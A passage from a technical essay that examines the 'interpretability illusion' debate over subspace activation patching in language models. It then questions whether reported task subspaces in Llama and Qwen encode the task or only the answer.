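Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. From the input x it computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value h₂ would affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ does the work. Suppose that the network runs on x = 1 and an experimenter copies various parts of h from a run on x = 5:

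| Copied part | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| everything except that diagonal | (3, −2, 5) | 1 |

Copying h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but copying along the diagonal between them works as well as copying h₃. Along the diagonal, the runs differ because of h₁, and the patch turns part of that difference into a change in h₂, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the result makes it look as if the network stores x along the diagonal.

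They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, repeats John's name as the giver of an object, and stops before the recipient. The model usually completes it with the name that occurs only once, in this case Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the feedforward network in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the name's position inside that feedforward network and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed, so a value above 100% means that the wrong name overtook it on average:

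| Copied part | Feedforward network, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| only the component that later steps can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward network, the single direction removed nearly half of the lead, although copying the whole vector slightly increased it. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the component that cannot influence the output. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside this network have no influence of their own on the output, because the network compresses 3,072 values into 768. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. (There, "readable" means readable by the three attention heads that copy the name.)

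Makelov and colleagues found effective directions even after replacing the feedforward weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that we can infer little about what the model has learned from finding such a direction. They recommend patching the residual stream, since every update at a position passes through it, and checking any subspace with evidence beyond its effect on the output.

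### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that differences between inputs will normally have components that cannot affect later steps, even when an experimenter copies a whole vector. They attribute a large component of this kind in a direction to the model's geometry rather than to an error.

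Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a faithful direction. In the copying network, the output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1). For h₃, which is (0, 0, 1), that component is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that copying along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so even h₃ would count as illusory.

Wu and colleagues' calculation depends on leaving the component at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a subspace using a vector of length 1, and with that length the output is 5. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but believe that it makes the discrepancy larger, whereas in this example it removes the discrepancy. The illusory diagonal also passes the test, because its readable component lies along (0, 2, 1) too. With a single output value, the test gives the same result for every direction that affects the output,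 so the copying network cannot show whether the test works in a real model.

The objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The direction in the feedforward network changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. The measure based on the lead can reach 50% without changing any answer, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a model often spreads one signal over several components, and that three components with this effect would together change the answer.

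The two groups agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues also found a direction for the name's position after layer 8. It changed the prediction in 70% of cases, close to the 74.8% that Makelov and colleagues measured.

### Which controls address the illusion

The design of Tang and colleagues gives some protection against the illusion. They patched the residual stream, and they chose the subspace from the activations and the correct answers without training it to make the patch succeed. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own patches on similar grounds, arguing that the illusion is unlikely when the method does not select subspaces for their patching effect.

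A later analysis, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), supports the second point. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector pushes the output the opposite way. They found that training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to select such parts, and that most of the excess disappears when the direction is trained to match the whole vector's effect instead. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the subspace never did better than the whole vector, so there is no sign of this inflation.

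Comparing the subspace with the rest of the vector does not rule out an illusion. In the copying network, the illusory diagonal gives the full effect and everything except the diagonal gives none (the last two rows of the table). The main result in Llama has the same pattern, with a strong effect inside the subspace and 0% outside. Comparing it with a random subspace does not rule out an illusion either, because an illusory direction is as specific as a faithful one. The protection against an illusion comes from where Tang and colleagues patched and how they chose the subspace.

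### The task or the answer

Makelov and colleagues had also searched for directions that change a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues raise another problem that applies more directly here, which is that such a direction may only return the answer from the run it came from. Finding one would be unsurprising and would not explain how the model recalls facts.

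Tang and colleagues avoid one fault of that experiment, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. But their patches always connect two runs with the same question. Suppose the intact prompt gives examples of capitals and ends with France, and the spoiled prompt also ends with France. By layer 30, the vector from the intact run may contain "Paris". Copying "Paris" would correct the answer just as well as copying the instruction to name a capital. The swaps have the same weakness. They keep the entity and change the relation, so the inserted vector may already contain the answer for the new relation.

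Tang and colleagues do not discuss this alternative, but several features of their experiments point towards it.

Hendel and colleagues obtained their best task vectors in the middle layers, and the function vectors of Todd and colleagues lost most of their effect in late layers, where few layers remain to carry out the task. In the translation experiments of Dumas and colleagues, vectors copied from late layers carried over the output word itself. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found that in small 12-layer models, the final prediction became the top word readable from the residual stream at layer 9.2 on average, and only at the last layer for 39% of positions. The late layers mostly added the answer as new content rather than rotating earlier content into it. If Llama works in a similar way, a subspace that fits the answer at layer 30 may not contain the task representation from the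 middle layers.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and Tang and colleagues patched layer 27, which is the last layer if they count from 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that copying the final token's vector after the last layer always has the same effect as replacing the whole input, because nothing else influences the prediction. A recovery of 100% would then follow from the design of the experiment.

**The fitting method.** The subspace consists of the directions that go together with the output vectors of the correct answers. The dot product of an activation hᵢ with the output vector yᵢ is roughly the score that the logit lens would give to the correct answer. Its average over all prompts is

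(1/n) Σ hᵢ · yᵢ = Σ σₖ (uₖ · vₖ)

Each discarded direction can contribute at most σₖ to this sum, and the method discards the directions with the smallest σₖ. It therefore favours directions that can raise the score of the correct answer directly. A subspace chosen in this way would restore accuracy near the last layer even if it contained no separate representation of the task. (In some experiments, Tang and colleagues estimated the subspace from the difference between activations for a task and for an entity alone, which depends less directly on the answers.)

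The subspaces have more dimensions than the tasks alone would require. If the model represented each of the 34 relations by one vector, regardless of the question, those vectors would span at most 34 dimensions, but the subspace has up to 73. The mismatch is greater for the choice between French and Spanish, where two task vectors would differ along a single direction but the subspace has 92 dimensions. The extra dimensions must reflect differences between questions with the same task, probably differences between their answers.

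Tang and colleagues repeated the swaps at every layer, using a new subspace for each. In the middle of the model, replacing the whole vector began to work at an earlier layer than replacing only the subspace. They interpret this as the task being present first and compressed into a few directions in later layers. The same pattern would also occur if the middle layers contain the task in directions unrelated to the output vectors, and replacing the subspace begins to work once the model has written the answer.

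In another test, the researchers gradually replaced relevant examples with irrelevant ones and measured how well the coordinates in the subspace aligned with a reference direction, which is the correct answer's output vector projected onto the subspace. This alignment had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy. A high correlation is unsurprising near the last layer, where the alignment is almost a measure of the prediction itself.

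The remaining tests can't distinguish an estimate of the task from a prediction of the answer. If the coordinates reflected a prediction, prompts that ask the same question in three formats would still have similar coordinates because they have the same answer. Relations with different kinds of answer, such as cities and languages, would still form separate clusters. The coordinates would also stabilize with more examples if the model were becoming more confident in its answer.

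A late vector may well contain both the task and the answer, and none of this proves that the subspace contains only the answer. Transfer to a new question, which Hendel and colleagues built into their method, would distinguish the two. An experimenter could copy the subspace from a prompt about Japan's capital into a spoiled prompt about France. If the model outputs "Tokyo", the patch carried the answer, and if it outputs "Paris", the patch carried the task. The experiment would be most informative in the middle layers, where enough layers remain for the model to look up the capital.

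### How widely the tasks share the subspace

Under the hypothesis, each relation is a position in one common subspace, so directions estimated from some relations should also be useful for others. A subspace can contain the task without being shared in this way. The closest test is the control with an unrelated task, where the subspace had almost no effect (3.3%, compared with 2.5% without any patch).

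Tang and colleagues present this as evidence that the learned subspace is specific to its tasks, but it also limits how far the subspace is shared. The two results are compatible if the unrelated task lies outside the family, but the theory doesn't specify in advance which relations belong to one family. If the researchers group relations by whether the subspace transfers between them, the hypothesis cannot fail. The result also fits the answer reading, because directions fitted to one set of answers would help little in producing different ones.

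The linear model gives another reason to be cautious about the control. In that model, a single task reveals only one direction, so a subspace fitted to one relation could miss most of the shared directions even if they exist.

A fairer test would estimate the subspace from 33 relations and patch the 34th. The main experiment held out questions but not relations, so it does not show whether the subspace covers a relation left out of the estimate. Repeating the test with fewer relations would show how many are needed before the subspace stops growing. If 20 relations gave nearly the same directions as 34, and those directions worked for the other 14, that would be direct evidence of shared coordinates. If each new relation added new directions, the geometry would be closer to that of Bu and colleagues, in which every task has its own direction.
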